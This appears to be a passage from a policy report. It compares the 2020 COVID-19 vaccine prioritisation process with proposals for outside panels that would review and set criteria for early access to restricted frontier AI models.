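Allocating the early COVID-19 vaccine supply was closer to drawing up an access list, because almost everyone had some claim to a dose and there were far too few. In July 2020, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, formed a committee at the request of two federal health agencies to suggest an order of priority. The committee released a draft on 1 September (Korsen, 2020, *National Academies Release Draft Framework for Equitable Allocation of a COVID-19 Vaccine*).

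The National Academies' *Discussion Draft of the Preliminary Framework for Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) allowed three and a half days for written public comment, from noon on a Tuesday until just before midnight that Friday. There was also a five-hour listening session on the Wednesday, advertised on Boston University's page of the same title.

Organised groups managed to take part. A schoolteacher spoke on the second day for the National Education Association, a union with 3 million members (DiMauro, 2020, *NEA Comments on the National Academy of Sciences’ Discussion Draft*). Hospitals sent a letter, dated the last day, through their national association, which had nearly 5,000 member organisations (American Hospital Association, 2020, *AHA Comments on NASEM’s Discussion Draft of the Preliminary Framework*). Smaller organisations had a harder time. A day into the comment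 period, the federal bureau that funds community health centres (BPHC) sent them an urgent bulletin asking for their views before Friday, because the centres saw how the pandemic was affecting poorer patients.

The final report of 2 October kept the draft's basic order, with health workers and first responders first and teachers in the second of four phases. The comments may have improved the details, but they did not move teachers into the first phase.

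The advice that states were expected to follow came from a different body, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The health secretary appoints outside experts as its voting members, with one place for a consumer representative. In a useful compromise between secrecy and openness, members prepare in closed working groups, where they can look at unpublished data, but debate and vote at meetings that anyone can watch and that include time for public comment.

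On 1 December, ten days before regulators authorised the first vaccine, the committee voted by 13 to 1 to start with health workers and residents of long-term care homes. On 20 December it voted, again by 13 to 1, to put people aged 75 and over next, along with about 30 million frontline workers such as police officers, teachers and grocery staff.

Unions and employers both lobbied over that second group. The United Food and Commercial Workers wanted early doses for grocery and meatpacking workers. Amazon sought them for its warehouse, grocery and data-centre staff, and Uber for its drivers. Unions and employers in the same industry generally wanted that industry's workers near the front, so the competition was mainly between industries, and between workers and older people. Unions might take sides in the same way over AI access, with the outsourcing firm's staff supporting its application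 and a rival's staff opposing it.

The open meetings may have changed the result. In November the committee considered a plan to vaccinate essential workers before people over 65 who lived at home. Critics could object only because the plan was public before the vote, and they pointed out that older people were much more likely to die. By the December vote, the committee had moved the over-75s up. It had also had more time to study the evidence, so the change can't be credited to the critics alone.

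States did not have to follow the advice. Nearly all of them started with health workers and care homes, where the case was strongest, but they soon diverged. Texas and Florida opened vaccination to everyone over 65 before the end of December. On 12 January 2021, 23 days after the committee's vote, the federal health secretary urged all states to do the same. Teachers and grocery workers, who had won a place near the front in the committee's advice, now had to compete for appointments with more than 50 million older people, if their state had made them eligible at all.

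Setting vaccine priorities caused little delay, because most of the process happened before doses were available. But people knew for months that a vaccine was likely, while customers may learn of a new AI model on the day its developer restricts it. Vaccine priorities also depended on age and occupation, which are easy to check. Nobody had to assess whether recipients would use a dose to harm others, so this case can't show how well an open process would handle security vetting.

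### How the durations compare

The table lists these processes alongside the periods that matter for AI access. Each AI head start is measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April.

| Process or period | Length |
|---|---|
| Written comment on the vaccine draft | 3.5 days |
| IGARD's advice, from papers to recommendation | 6 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days |
| **Federal review of a covered model** | **Up to 30 days** |
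| Patient-data request, median up to May 2018 | About 50 days |
| **Head start until Claude Fable 5** | **63 days** |
| Vaccine framework, from forming the committee to the final report | Two to three months |
| **Head start until Kimi K3** | **100 days** |
| Cambridge board's hearings | About four months |
| Cambridge's halt, from the first vote to the final decision | About seven months |
| One drug company's patient-data request, from early advice to support | Nine months |

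The nine-month case was a request on behalf of the drug company Takeda for bowel cancer patients' records. The advisory group discussed it in November 2024 and supported it in August 2025. The dates don't show whether the group, NHS England or the applicant caused the delay.

A hearing held during a head start needn't delay the first partners, because they are already using the model. Outsiders who worked alongside officials during the 30-day federal review would also add no delay if they finished on time.

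### Setting criteria in advance

Writing the criteria is the slowest job and the easiest to do in advance. A panel working at the pace of the Cambridge board would take twice as long as the 63-day head start if it began on the day of a release. If it began in January, it could finish by the end of April, and its criteria could govern releases for the rest of the year. The National Academies likewise finished their vaccine framework ten weeks before the first authorisation, without knowing which vaccine would come first or how many doses there would be.

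For this work, the panel would need only a general account of what models can do, which the developer could give in public without revealing secrets.

Criteria written in advance might fit a new model badly. Rules for choosing who repairs software would be little use for GPT-Rosalind, where the danger is biological. The panel could write separate criteria for each kind of danger, or meet again for a few days when something unexpected appears. The vaccine case also suggests that careful advice may be abandoned in a rush. If the developer hasn't promised to follow the criteria, it could drop them within weeks under pressure from customers or officials.

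### A standing panel bound to confidentiality

Somebody still has to apply the criteria, and IGARD's workload shows roughly how quickly outsiders could do it. IGARD usually considered five or six applications in a full-day meeting, spending about 40 minutes on each. At that pace, a panel would need nine days to review fifty organisations, about as many as Anthropic admitted in April, and 27 days to review the 150 or so that Anthropic added in June. The earlier English group handled up to 14 applications at a meeting, spending about half as long on each, so it could have reviewed the April list in four days and the June list in eleven.

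A panel that met every working day could therefore review the April list during a 30-day federal review, and the June list too if it worked at the faster pace. Reviewing the 20 or so organisations that received GPT-5.6 would take less than a week. No panel could review thousands of individual applicants to Daybreak, so reviewers would have to concentrate on difficult cases and a random sample of the rest, as IGARD did from 2019.

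Members would need security checks and confidentiality agreements before the first release, because vetting them afterwards could use up the whole head start. They should see the names, the reasons and any commercial ties between applicant and developer, but they wouldn't need the classified test or details of unrepaired flaws. Officials could still refuse to share the customer lists. The three cases don't show whether that refusal would be justified, because the patient-data group works mostly in the open and the other two bodies had no list of vulnerable organisations to protect. A trial with a few vetted members and one developer would provide better evidence.

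The panel could publish its minutes once partners had repaired their systems, leaving out the names of poorly defended organisations. It would also need some protection from its host. The English experience suggests settling the panel's terms of reference before its first meeting, appointing deputies so that it can always form a quorum, and paying for enough reading time. An emergency rule would help too, such as one allowing the developer to admit a power company under attack immediately, on condition that the panel reviewed the decision within a week.

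### Review after the event

Reviewing choices afterwards doesn't delay defenders, so it suits a first list drawn up in a hurry, like Anthropic's in April. Reviewers could ask whether paying customers had done better than similar non-customers, and whether partners had fixed any flaws. They could work at their own pace and publish much more once the flaws were fixed. Knowing that a review was coming would also give the developer a reason to record why it chose each partner.

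A late review can't help a hospital that criminals attacked while it was waiting for access, but it can improve decisions about the next model if its findings have consequences. The organisations that broke their patient-data agreements kept their access, and a power company that relied on a model for its defences would also be hard to cut off. A developer could let such a partner keep its current model under closer supervision and give another applicant its place in early access to the next one.
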